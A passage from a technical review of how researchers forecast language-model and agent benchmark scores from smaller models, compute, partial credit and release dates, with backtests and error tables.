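Meta reported a much longer extrapolation in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its researchers trained models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and fitted a straight line relating compute to answer loss on ARC Challenge. They then extended the line to their flagship 405-billion-parameter model, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest compute budget in the fit. They describe the resulting accuracy forecast as "quite accurate" and only slightly too low, but give no figure for the error and show no other benchmark.

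The second step forecast much less far ahead. To fit the S-shaped curve, Meta's researchers added models from the earlier Llama 2 family, the largest of which used roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, while the flagship used about 45 times as much. The Llama 2 models already scored well above chance on school science questions, so Meta had measured much of the rise in accuracy before making the forecast. Using the older models was sensible, and it worked even though their tokenizer and training text differed from the flagship's. But this method can't be used to forecast an ability that no existing model has.

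The ladder missed the same benchmark by 17%, even though its first step extrapolated over a far shorter range. One possible reason for the difference is that a very strong model is near the flat top of the curve, where even a sizable error in loss changes predicted accuracy only slightly. It is hard to say more from one benchmark with no published error. Meta's researchers say the method can forecast a score before training begins, but they give no dated prediction, so this too is best treated as a backtest.

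### The questions that Clustering-on-Difficulty leaves out

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, takes a different approach to predicting the performance of a 70-billion-parameter model. Like the earlier work by Hu and colleagues, it allows for performance to improve at different rates on different questions. Its method, *Clustering-on-Difficulty*, first groups the questions by difficulty.

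They trained eight smaller models, from 122 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model attempted every question 100 times, and the researchers averaged the pass rates over three neighboring checkpoints. They grouped questions whose pass rates rose in a similar way and fitted each group with

y(C) = g + (1 − g) · exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

where C is compute, g is the score from guessing, and c allows for a ceiling below 100%. They then discarded groups that barely improved with compute or whose fitted ceiling was very low, forecast the rest, and used another curve to convert the score on the surviving questions into a score on the full benchmark.

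Before any of this, they removed every question that none of the smaller models had solved. They say they can't estimate when the ability to answer such questions will emerge. After all the filtering, 94% of the questions remained in MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 77% in the mathematics benchmark MATH, and only 53% in BBH, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks. Many of the questions removed from MATH were hard, with pass rates near zero. BBH lost questions of every difficulty, some because their pass rates rose and fell without much net progress.

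The target model used about 27 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. It actually scored between 48% (MATH) and 89% (GSM8K) on the eight benchmarks, so it met or nearly met the 50% threshold for usable performance on all of them. The table gives the errors in percentage points of accuracy. The last row is a simple comparison calculated from the published scores.

| Forecast | Average error | Largest error |
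|---|---|---|
| Clustering-on-Difficulty | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| The same, without help from Qwen2-72B | 2.65 | 4.98 |
| One curve from compute to accuracy | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| One curve from compute to resampled pass rate | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Two steps, through training loss | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| Copying Qwen2-72B's scores | 2.62 | 5.96 |

Xu and colleagues calibrated the conversion from surviving questions to the full benchmark using results from Qwen2-72B, a public model about the same size as the target. This helped most on MATH, where it cut the error from 4.0 points to 0.8. So for the questions that the small models couldn't solve, the information came largely from a model that could already solve them. Without Qwen2-72B, the method did about as well on average as assuming that the new model would match it. Calibrating this way is fine for a company catching up with a rival, but it is useless for predicting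 an ability that no model has yet.

Xu and colleagues say they grouped the questions without using the target's results, although an appendix describes nine pass rates per question, one more than the number of smaller models. They also compared how well several grouping methods predicted the target's results. Ordinary k-means clustering had an average error of 3.06 points, twice that of the method they recommend.

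The forecasts were somewhat worse when the training or architecture changed. When the developers gave all the models a final round of high-quality text, the average error rose to 2.2 points and the largest to 4.8. For a target with a different architecture, which activates only part of its network for each token, the average was 3.1 and the largest 8.1. The method also works less well for smaller targets of around 10 billion parameters, because the smaller models used for the fit can't yet solve many of the questions. For these targets, Xu and colleagues recommend PassUntil, the method of repeated attempts that Hu and colleagues had developed.

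### How many tasks follow a simple curve?

Good forecasts on eight well-chosen benchmarks don't show how a typical task behaves. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published results from Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of many sizes on several collections of text and scored them on 46 tasks. They plotted each task's scores against loss on held-out text and checked whether the scores followed a simple formula that becomes a straight line after transforming the loss. Scores followed the formula on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

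The 39% is the share of tasks with a close fit, not the share of successful forecasts, because Lourie and colleagues held no larger models out of the fit. Some of the 18 close fits might have failed beyond the data. On the other hand, the tasks that took off suddenly counted as failures because an S-shaped curve described them better, and Bhagia's second step uses such a curve. It could describe some of those tasks once the data included the climb, though fitting it before the climb would still be difficult.

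Which training text looked better could depend on the text used to measure the loss. Gadre's group had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mix. On HellaSwag, the two sets of models followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code, the C4 models seemed to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better with one measure and C4 with the other.

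The setup of the test mattered as well. Ten tasks also appeared in a second project, whose models had a different design and often saw different prompts. Three of them showed clearly different trends:

| Task | Gadre's results | Second project's results |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | changes direction | clean curve |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | visible trend | no trend |
| MMLU | improves | improves, with a different shape and amount of noise |

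Gadre's version of CommonsenseQA had fewer answer choices. For BoolQ, Lourie and colleagues attribute the lack of a trend to the narrow range of losses in the second project, so a wider range might reveal one. They left out Social IQa because some of Gadre's results came from software with a faulty answer key, which can itself make a curve irregular.

A developer can arguably avoid much of this by keeping the training text fixed. In 2026 Lourie and colleagues themselves cited work by Mayilvahanan and others showing that, with the same text, a given training loss corresponds to the same ability even when the size, architecture or tokenizer changes. A ladder built for one planned model uses the same text throughout. But Xu and colleagues report exceptions. At the same loss, their smaller models could beat larger ones on a Chinese exam, and models trained with a constant learning rate (the size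 of each training adjustment) did better on GSM8K than models whose rate fell over time.

Other papers changed the forecasting method. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* proposes training a neural network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens. It argues that averaging these losses hides useful signals and that no simple family of curves fits every task. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to the training budget, without the intermediate loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also predicts scores directly from compute. It fits an S-shaped curve near the top of the range of scores at each budget to estimate what a developer could achieve with current methods.

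The evidence is mixed on whether to forecast accuracy directly or forecast loss first. In Xu's comparison, the direct curve beat the two-step forecast by about two points, but in Bhagia's, predicting accuracy directly from model size and data produced errors averaging more than 30 points. These results don't settle which method is better, because the two groups used different curves and Xu's two-step forecast went through training loss instead of answer loss. Neither method helps when every small model scores at chance.

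### Forecasts from models still at chance

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied that harder case using checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public model series, on four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences. Every 3-billion-parameter (3B) checkpoint scored at or near chance, while the 7B and 13B models began to improve before the end of training. Snell and colleagues fitted their forecasts on the 3B checkpoints alone and tried to predict the training loss at which scores would start to rise.

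Snell and colleagues took their signal from *fine-tuning*, or training a model further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned checkpoint starts to improve at a higher loss than an ordinary one, and training on more examples moves that point earlier. The researchers measured how the point moved with the number of examples, then extrapolated the trend down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

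A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. All four forecasts succeeded when the fit included all the 3B checkpoints. The later checkpoints were then removed to see how early a forecast could still succeed.

| Task | Longest successful lead in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These leads are short compared with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast, as Snell and colleagues point out. But OpenAI's smaller models could already solve the problems in its fit, while here the ordinary scores gave almost nothing to extrapolate. The jumps on CommonsenseQA and MMLU remained when Snell and colleagues plotted a probability-based measure instead of accuracy, as the MMLU jump did in Du's results.

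The GSM8K result is a little weaker than the table suggests. The lead is measured from the earliest successful forecast, but a later forecast with more data narrowly failed. Three of the 3B checkpoints had also technically started to improve, but all three scored below 3%. Always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6%, so nobody would have noticed the improvement at the time.

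A successful forecast in this test gives the point where improvement begins, but not how high the score will go or when it will reach a usable threshold. All four tasks were already known to jump, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. Snell and colleagues also compared possible formulas on the same four tasks, with the true answers available.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the answer. On APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of the problems and the 70B model solved 0.16%. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. A model with 325 billion parameters would be more than four times the size of the 70B model, but its loss would be only about 0.15 lower. An error of 0.1 in the predicted loss,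 which would have counted as a success on the other four tasks, could therefore change the predicted size by a factor of two or more. Checking the forecast would require a larger model trained on the Llama 2 data, and Meta trained its next family of models on a different mix of data.

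## 2024 to 2026: partial credit and forecasts for agent tasks

The forecasts described so far were for problems that a model answers in a single response. *Agents* are language models connected to software that carries out their commands and returns the results, so the model can take dozens of actions in a row. Typical tasks are repairing a fault in a large program or breaking into a simulated computer network.

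Weak agents almost never finish a task that takes many actions, because success rates multiply across actions as they do across the tokens of an answer. An agent that gets each of 50 actions right 90% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per action, it succeeds 61% of the time. Repeated sampling worked for short programs in 2023, but an agent's attempt can take hours, and an agent with a success rate of one in a thousand needs an average of a thousand attempts to succeed once.

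Partial credit is a signal that takes fewer resources to collect. Some benchmarks award it for reaching milestones, and others use a rubric, which lists separate points for a grader to check in the finished work.

### Two estimates of a small success rate

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to turn partial progress into an estimated success rate for the whole task. Their *milestone method* assumes that an agent can only finish by reaching every milestone in a fixed order:

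P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that an agent reaches the second milestone after reaching the first. Researchers measure it by starting the agent with the earlier work done, either by a person or by the agent itself in a successful run.

Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each one 10% of the time, for an overall rate of 0.1%. A hundred full attempts would probably all fail. A hundred attempts at each milestone cost about the same, because each covers only part of the task, and they yield around ten successes per milestone. The typical error of the estimate falls from about three times the true rate to about half of it. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that splitting a task this way never makes the estimate noisier, provided the milestones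 really are necessary. (Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds with the exact one.)

If the agent can't pass a milestone at all, Phuong's group turned to *expert best-of-N*. At each step the model proposes N possible actions, and the researchers sort them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. If the expert picks number i₁ at the first step, i₂ at the second and so on for k steps, the estimate is

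P(task) ≈ 1/[i₁(i₁ + 1)] × 1/[i₂(i₂ + 1)] × … × 1/[iₖ(iₖ + 1)]

If the expert chooses the first proposal twice and then the third, the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%. The formula comes from information theory. It counts choosing the i-th proposal as giving the agent log₂[i(i + 1)] bits of information, and each bit halves the estimate.

### Ten tasks with known success rates

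Højmark and colleagues checked both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could already do at least occasionally, so that they could compare the estimates with measured success rates. The tasks involved running programs, searching folders and solving logic and mathematics problems. Each task had two to eight milestones. The researchers picked tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should favor the milestone method. They ran 100 full attempts at each task and 100 at each milestone.

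They graded the full attempts in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer at every milestone, in order. Outcome grading required only a correct final answer, which is usually what a user cares about.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Best-of-N estimate | Measured, strict grading | Measured, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% | 5.0% | 30% | 40% |
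| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 0.0% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 13.8% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 1.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 0.4% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 5.5% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 1.7% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 0.2% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 95.2% | 0.4% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the milestone method did well, and only one measured rate fell outside its 97.5% interval. Under outcome grading, all ten estimates were too low, by 14 points on average, and seven measured rates fell outside the interval. Two of those seven, for marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, missed by less than two points, which could easily be chance with 100 attempts. The gaps of 40 points on the scavenger hunt and 35 points on freon volume are too large to plausibly be chance.

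The milestone method underestimates how often agents succeed because multiplying the milestone rates counts only the attempts that follow the planned route. Agents can also do the parts in a different order, skip one, or get an intermediate answer wrong and still end up with the right result.

For example, suppose a software repair has three milestones: find the faulty file, reproduce the fault, and write a patch that passes the tests. An agent finds the file 60% of the time. When it does, it reproduces the fault 50% of the time, and when it reproduces the fault, it writes a working patch 70% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 21%. But if the agent also writes a patch when it fails to reproduce the fault, and that patch works 40% of the time, its true success rate is 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 33%.

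The bias can be worse for a weaker agent. If the three rates are 20%, 10% and 30%, multiplying them gives 0.6%. If patches written without reproducing the fault work 15% of the time, the true rate is 3.3%, because this agent gets most of its successes by the shortcut. The estimate was too low by a factor of 1.6 for the strong agent and 5.5 for the weak one. A forecaster who used these estimates would think the weak agent was much further from success than it is, and would also overestimate how fast agents were improving. In the measured data, the ratio was also largest on the hardest task, agent script, where the estimate was 0.1% and the measured rate was 3%. However, that rate comes from only three successes in a hundred attempts, and the estimate was also too low under strict grading.

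Expert best-of-N did much worse, with estimates that were below the measured success rates on every task and hardly tracked them. Its estimate for double then double, in which the agent has to keep doubling a number, was 0.4%, half its estimate for agent script. The agent actually succeeded 96% of the time on double then double and 3% of the time on agent script. The formula gives a step a 50% chance even when the expert accepts the model's top proposal, so the estimate for a task with eight easy steps is at most (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%. Adding trivial steps to the end of a task would lower its estimate further. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no formula can reliably convert the expert's bits into a success rate, since an easy task with many steps and a hard task with few can have the same number of bits.

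They used only three expert-guided runs per task and left failed runs out of the average. Leaving out failed runs should raise the estimates, so it can't explain why they were too low.

### When every milestone is at zero

Partial credit can also show no more progress than the full score. Phuong's Implement paper task had four milestones. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each made ten unguided attempts at every milestone and failed all of them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a 2026 reanalysis of this result, notes that Phuong's group put the upper limit on the chance of completing the task at less than one in 2,700.

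That limit is much tighter than the number of failures alone would justify. Under the same statistical assumptions, ten failures at an undivided task would give an upper limit of about 28%, and forty failures would give about 9%. Most of the remaining reduction comes from multiplying four small numbers, so it depends on the assumption that all four milestones are necessary. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also raises the concern that the prepared starting point for a milestone may not resemble the state an agent would reach on its own.

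Forecasters cannot extrapolate from forty failures. Smaller milestones might have helped, but someone would have had to guess which ones a weak model could reach.

### Partial scores and finished work

A retrospective test of partial credit needs a task that no model could finish when researchers first published partial scores, but that a later model did finish. Simulated cyberattacks suit this because they are long and a program can record how far the agent gets. In The Last Ones, which Folkerts and colleagues described in 2026, an agent must steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the attack's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, and an agent gets credit for each milestone it reaches. The evaluation used five independent runs, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

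An average milestone score can hide the event a forecaster wants to predict. If five runs all stop at milestone 3, the average is 3. If they reach milestones 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, the average is also 3, but one run has completed the attack. Published scores are more useful for forecasting if they include the result of every run. Including the token budget also helps, because an agent with more tokens may get further.

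Rubric scores raise a similar conversion problem. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling accounts and recording invoices. Experts wrote an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each task. Each model attempted every task eight times.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks fully correct at least once in eight attempts |
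|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 20.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 21.5% |

No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks right in all eight attempts, a measure closer to the consistency an employer would want from an accountant. The ranking of the two models also depends on the measure, although they differ by only about two tasks on full success.

Multiplying per-criterion success rates would be badly wrong here as well. If Claude Fable 5 met each criterion independently 56.4% of the time, it would meet all ten criteria of a median task in 0.3% of attempts, and at least once in eight attempts 2.6% of the time. The actual figure was 20.1%. Some tasks are easier or have fewer criteria, and an agent that understands a task will tend to meet most of its criteria together. A forecaster therefore has to learn from data how the share of criteria met relates to the share of tasks completed,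 as with answer loss and accuracy.

Pass rates also depend on the passing rule. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) graded agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. A language model scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. To pass, a result needs a weighted average of at least 85% and no part below 3. With four equally weighted parts, scores of 5, 4, 4 and 4 pass, while scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 fail, although both add up to 85% of the maximum. The best agents passed 54.55% of the tasks, and 32.3% of all runs passed.

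Scores on EverydayBench also depend on the grading date, because the judge checks claims against live web pages. When Huang and colleagues regraded the same outputs, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30, because prices and availability had changed. Fresh runs by the same agents a month apart showed no such decline. Someone who compared an old model's saved outputs with a new model's fresh ones would therefore overstate the improvement unless they corrected for the delay in grading.

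Neither study is a retrospective test, since both report models that could already finish some of the tasks.

### Predicting agent scores from other benchmarks

Researchers can also forecast agent performance without looking at partial progress. Ruan and colleagues, whose registered forecasts from May 2024 came up earlier, built a *capability index* from about 100 public models. They used principal component analysis to condense each model's scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming into three numbers. These accounted for about 97% of the variation in the scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%.

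They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the index to the score on a new task:

score = h / (1 + e^−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three index values, h is the highest attainable score, usually 1, and the other constants are estimated from the weaker models. Within a model family, the index rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but some families get much more ability from the same compute. The index accounts for this difference, so models from many developers can be placed on one curve.

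The index is a continuous summary of how often a model succeeds on other tests. It isn't partial credit, because it doesn't measure how far the model got on the task being forecast.

The table gives the typical errors, in points on a 100-point scale, for the stronger models that Ruan's group left out of the fit. Each error is the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Task | Error using the index | Error using training compute |
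|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 6 | 11 |
| Persian-QA | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |
| GSM8K, with step-by-step prompting | 8 | 21 |
| AgentBench | 1.5 | not available |
| AgentBoard | 6 | not available |

For AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve on weaker models and forecast the scores of the best performers, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. They couldn't use training compute because the developers hadn't disclosed it. The errors are small, but they come from only one or two held-out models. Programming had the largest weight in both forecasts, so a model's score on the short problems of HumanEval was a useful predictor of its performance as an agent.

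This test gives less warning than it seems to, because placing GPT-4 on the curve required its scores on the standard benchmarks, which were available only once the model existed. The method therefore predicts how well an existing model will act as an agent from, for example, how well it writes short programs. That can save an expensive evaluation. Forecasting a model that nobody has trained yet would first require predicting its index, for example from how the index changes with compute within the model's family.

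Ruan and colleagues did not check their registered forecasts on the two agent benchmarks, so the evidence there remains a backtest. They did check them on the supposedly emergent tasks and on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the forecasts held up when models reasoned step by step. With ordinary prompting, they were "a bit off" but followed the general trend.

In another backtest, on transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the forecast predicted the rise but not its shape. Ruan's group suggest that none of their standard benchmarks measures that skill well. On two newer, harder benchmarks, GPQA and the most difficult MATH problems, they had to raise the compute cap to get enough models that scored above the floor. Even an index that draws on many models needs some of them to show a little of the ability.

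### Forecasts by calendar date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods for forecasting the best score that any model would reach by a given date. Each method starts from either training compute or release date. Some predict the benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve. Others first predict a measure of general ability, either the first number of a capability index like Ruan's or a model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, and then convert it into the benchmark score. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

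The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Pimpale's group sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the oldest group to forecast the second, on the oldest two to forecast the third, and on the oldest three to forecast the newest. This *expanding window* mimics a forecaster who learns more as time passes. They measured errors on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted them only for frontier models, those that no earlier model (or, for compute, no smaller one) had beaten.

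| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Capability index | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Typical errors ranged from 8 to 20 points, depending on the method. Few models were at the frontier, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Some test windows covered only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about forecasts made further ahead. They don't report how accurate it would have been to assume that the best score would stay the same, which might be hard to beat over two months.

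They then used release date and Elo rating to forecast three agent benchmarks. This was the second-best method in the backtest, and they chose it because both inputs are public for nearly all leading models. Agents fix real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, complete security exercises in Cybench, and do machine-learning research in RE-Bench, where the human expert baseline is a score of 1. The backtest had included no agent tasks, so its error of 0.095 may not apply to these forecasts.

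| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple agent software | Forecast for January 2026, best agent software | Best guess for reaching a high score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

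The forecast dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are for models running with the best agent software. With simple software, the best guess for when a model will reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified is January 2028, almost two years later. A model's score can vary widely with the tools, prompts and retries around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple software that Pimpale's group used, and 62.2% with the best public system. This 29-point gap is larger than any of the average errors in the backtest.

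These are registered forecasts, since Pimpale's group published them in 2025 for models that didn't yet exist, but they are still hard to score against later results. A result of 75% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 would have been 21 points above the 54% forecast and 12 below the 87% forecast, and a judge would have to decide which kind of agent software had produced it. OpenAI also said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Exposure in training can raise scores without any gain in ability, and faulty tests can lower them, so even an exact match with 87% would be weak evidence that the method works.

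Pimpale's group also fitted their curves almost entirely to models that predate reasoning models, and warned that their forecasts might therefore be too low. The interval for RE-Bench spans nearly eight years, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

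## 2025: a backtest over five orders of magnitude of compute

OpenAI's 2023 coding forecast extrapolated across a factor of 1,000 in compute, but outsiders couldn't repeat it or find out how far it could extrapolate before failing. In September 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues published a test that could address both limitations, using open models and mathematics problems. They chose the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, because they knew of no other public family with many sizes, many checkpoints and a known number of training tokens for each. With up to eight checkpoints per size, the data covered about five orders of magnitude of training compute. The target was the largest model after 300 billion tokens, or about 2.16 × 10²² FLOP.

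The models attempted 128 random problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 128 from MATH (competition mathematics). Each checkpoint was to try each problem at least 16,384 times, then continue until it had ten successes or 32,768 attempts. In total, they made about 500 million attempts on GSM8K and 400 million on MATH. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the GSM8K attempts alone cost more than $112,000 in computing time. However, their formula uses 320,000 attempts per problem where their text gives 32,000, so the true cost was probably closer to $10,000 or $20,000.

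If a model solves a problem in s of n attempts, its pass@k is the share of possible groups of k of those attempts that include at least one success. With 32,768 attempts, one success gives a pass@10,000 of 31% and none gives zero, so one lucky answer changes the estimate a lot when k is large.

Unlike OpenAI, Schaeffer and colleagues averaged pass@k over the problems before taking the logarithm. This let them include problems that some model never solved, but the easy problems dominate the score when k is small.

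### Three laws for the same score

Each law predicts −log(pass@k) from something different:

1. From training compute C: −log(pass@k) = E + A/C^α
2. From parameters N and training tokens D: −log(pass@k) = E + A/N^β + B/D^γ
3. From reference solutions: −log(pass@k) = E + K · G^κ

G is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the model assigns to the benchmark's worked solutions. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each law and each k. E is the floor that remains no matter how good the model gets.

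The first law gives the same forecast for any two checkpoints with equal compute. For example, it gives the same forecast for the 410-million-parameter model after 300 billion tokens and the 12-billion-parameter model after 10 billion, because both have used the same number of operations. The second law can give them different forecasts, and it fitted the whole set of checkpoints more closely.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the first law follows from the second if developers always divide compute between parameters and tokens in the best way. For a fixed product of N and D, the best division is where

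β · A/N^β = γ · B/D^γ

At that point, a 1% increase in parameters would help as much as a 1% increase in tokens. Substituting this back into the second law gives the first, with α = βγ/(β + γ). If a model has r times the ideal number of parameters for its compute, the part of −log(pass@k) above the floor grows by a factor of

(γ · r^(−β) + β · r^γ) / (β + γ)

With β and γ both at 0.3, a model four times too large for its compute has only 9% more reducible error, but one a hundred times too large has more than double. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, which is about 25 per parameter for the largest model and 21,000 for the smallest. Some of the scatter around the compute law therefore probably comes from how the family was trained. A developer planning one large model could avoid this by training the small ones with a similar ratio of tokens to parameters.

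### How far ahead the forecasts worked

The researchers measured each law's error as a percentage of the target's true −log(pass@k) and repeated the fit as they moved the compute cap closer to the target.

For one attempt and for 100 attempts, the compute law became reliable on GSM8K once the fit included checkpoints within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. That required models trained with roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, enough to train the 410-million-parameter model on 88 billion tokens. The error then leveled off at about 10%. For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed checkpoints within about 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of 30), and the error leveled off much higher, at a value the researchers describe only as below 100%.

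The data span five orders of magnitude of compute, but the usable lead was at most two orders of magnitude, or 100-fold. That is a tenth of the lead in OpenAI's forecast, which used the same general form of scaling law. Schaeffer and colleagues note that OpenAI sorted its problems by difficulty and dropped some, and they ask how much this helped the forecast.

The parameters-and-tokens law extrapolated slightly further, over 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. Its tighter fit gave it a small advantage at low k and none at high k. Even when the fit included the target, the target was among the worst-fitted points. This is a good reason not to choose a forecasting formula by how well it fits models already trained.

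Forecasts with the shortest leads are also easier than they look. The cap applies to compute, so as it rises, the fit includes earlier checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model itself, and the forecast is partly about how a training run will continue. The backtest also had only one target, so an error of 10% could be better or worse than the method usually achieves.

### What a 10% error means

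An error of 10% in −log(pass) turns a true success rate p into a forecast of p^1.1 or p^0.9.

| True success rate | −log(pass) | Forecast if 10% too high | Forecast if 10% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 3.00 | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 1.61 | 17.0% | 23.5% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 57.0% | 63.1% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 94.5% | 95.5% |

The forecast is never off by more than four percentage points. That would be excellent for a model that succeeds 60% of the time, but at a 5% success rate, the forecast could be a quarter too low or a third too high. Converting errors in −log(pass) to success rates also makes the poor result for 10,000 attempts look less bad. If a model solves 90% of problems within 10,000 attempts, a 50% error in −log(pass) gives a forecast of 85% or 95%.

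The target belongs near the top of this table, where success rates are lowest. For one attempt on GSM8K, the second law has a floor of 3.87, or a success rate of 2.1%. The fit was loose at the target, so its rate may have been somewhat higher, but probably no more than a few percent. In Snell's experiments, always giving the most common answer in the training data scored 2.6%, and Du and colleagues had already found that no Pythia model beats chance on GSM8K. So in single attempts, the target crossed no threshold that a user would care about.

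Allowing many attempts does little to change this. Someone with 10,000 answers to a school mathematics problem still has to find the right one, and without an answer key that is about as hard as solving the problem. Lucky guesses also count as correct, and a model that hits the right number by chance once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly hit it within 10,000.

The fitted floors also make the laws useless for predicting when the ability would arrive. The compute law's floor for one attempt is about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the success rate above 14%. The second law, fitted to the same checkpoints, puts the limit at 2%, so both laws imply that a model would never solve half the problems.

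### Stable constants and ordinary forecasts

On GSM8K, the constants of the reference-solution law hardly changed as the compute cap changed, even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The constants of the other two laws settled only when the cap was within 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target's compute. Despite this difference, the reference-solution law's forecasts were about as accurate as the others', slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k. On MATH, its constants were stable over a shorter range.

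Stable constants show that the low-compute models follow a consistent curve, but not that the target lies on it. Suppose every fit gives the same curve, which puts the target at 3.3 when the true value is 3.0. The error is then 10% at every lead, and more data from low-compute models won't reduce it. The full fit, against which stability is judged, also relies almost entirely on lower-compute checkpoints, so a target that departs from their pattern barely affects it.

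The bigger problem with calling this a forecast is that the third law has no variable for compute, parameters or tokens. Getting the target's pass rate from it requires the target's G, and the backtest includes no step that predicts G from weaker models, so the target has to be trained and score the reference solutions first. In a summary of the work, Schaeffer and colleagues present the law as a robust signal for long-range forecasting, but they tested a conversion from one measurement of a finished model to another. That conversion is still useful, because scoring 128 written solutions takes far less compute than generating millions of attempts.

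A forecast made before training would also need a curve that predicts G from compute, and that curve too would be fitted only to models below the cap. For example, suppose the law is −log(pass) = 0.05 · G^1.5 and the target's true G is 16. The true −log(pass) is then 3.2, a success rate of 4.1%. If the curve predicts a G of 17.6, 10% too high, the forecast falls to 2.5%. If the conversion from G to −log(pass) adds another 10% error in the same direction, the forecast falls to 1.7%, less than half the true rate.

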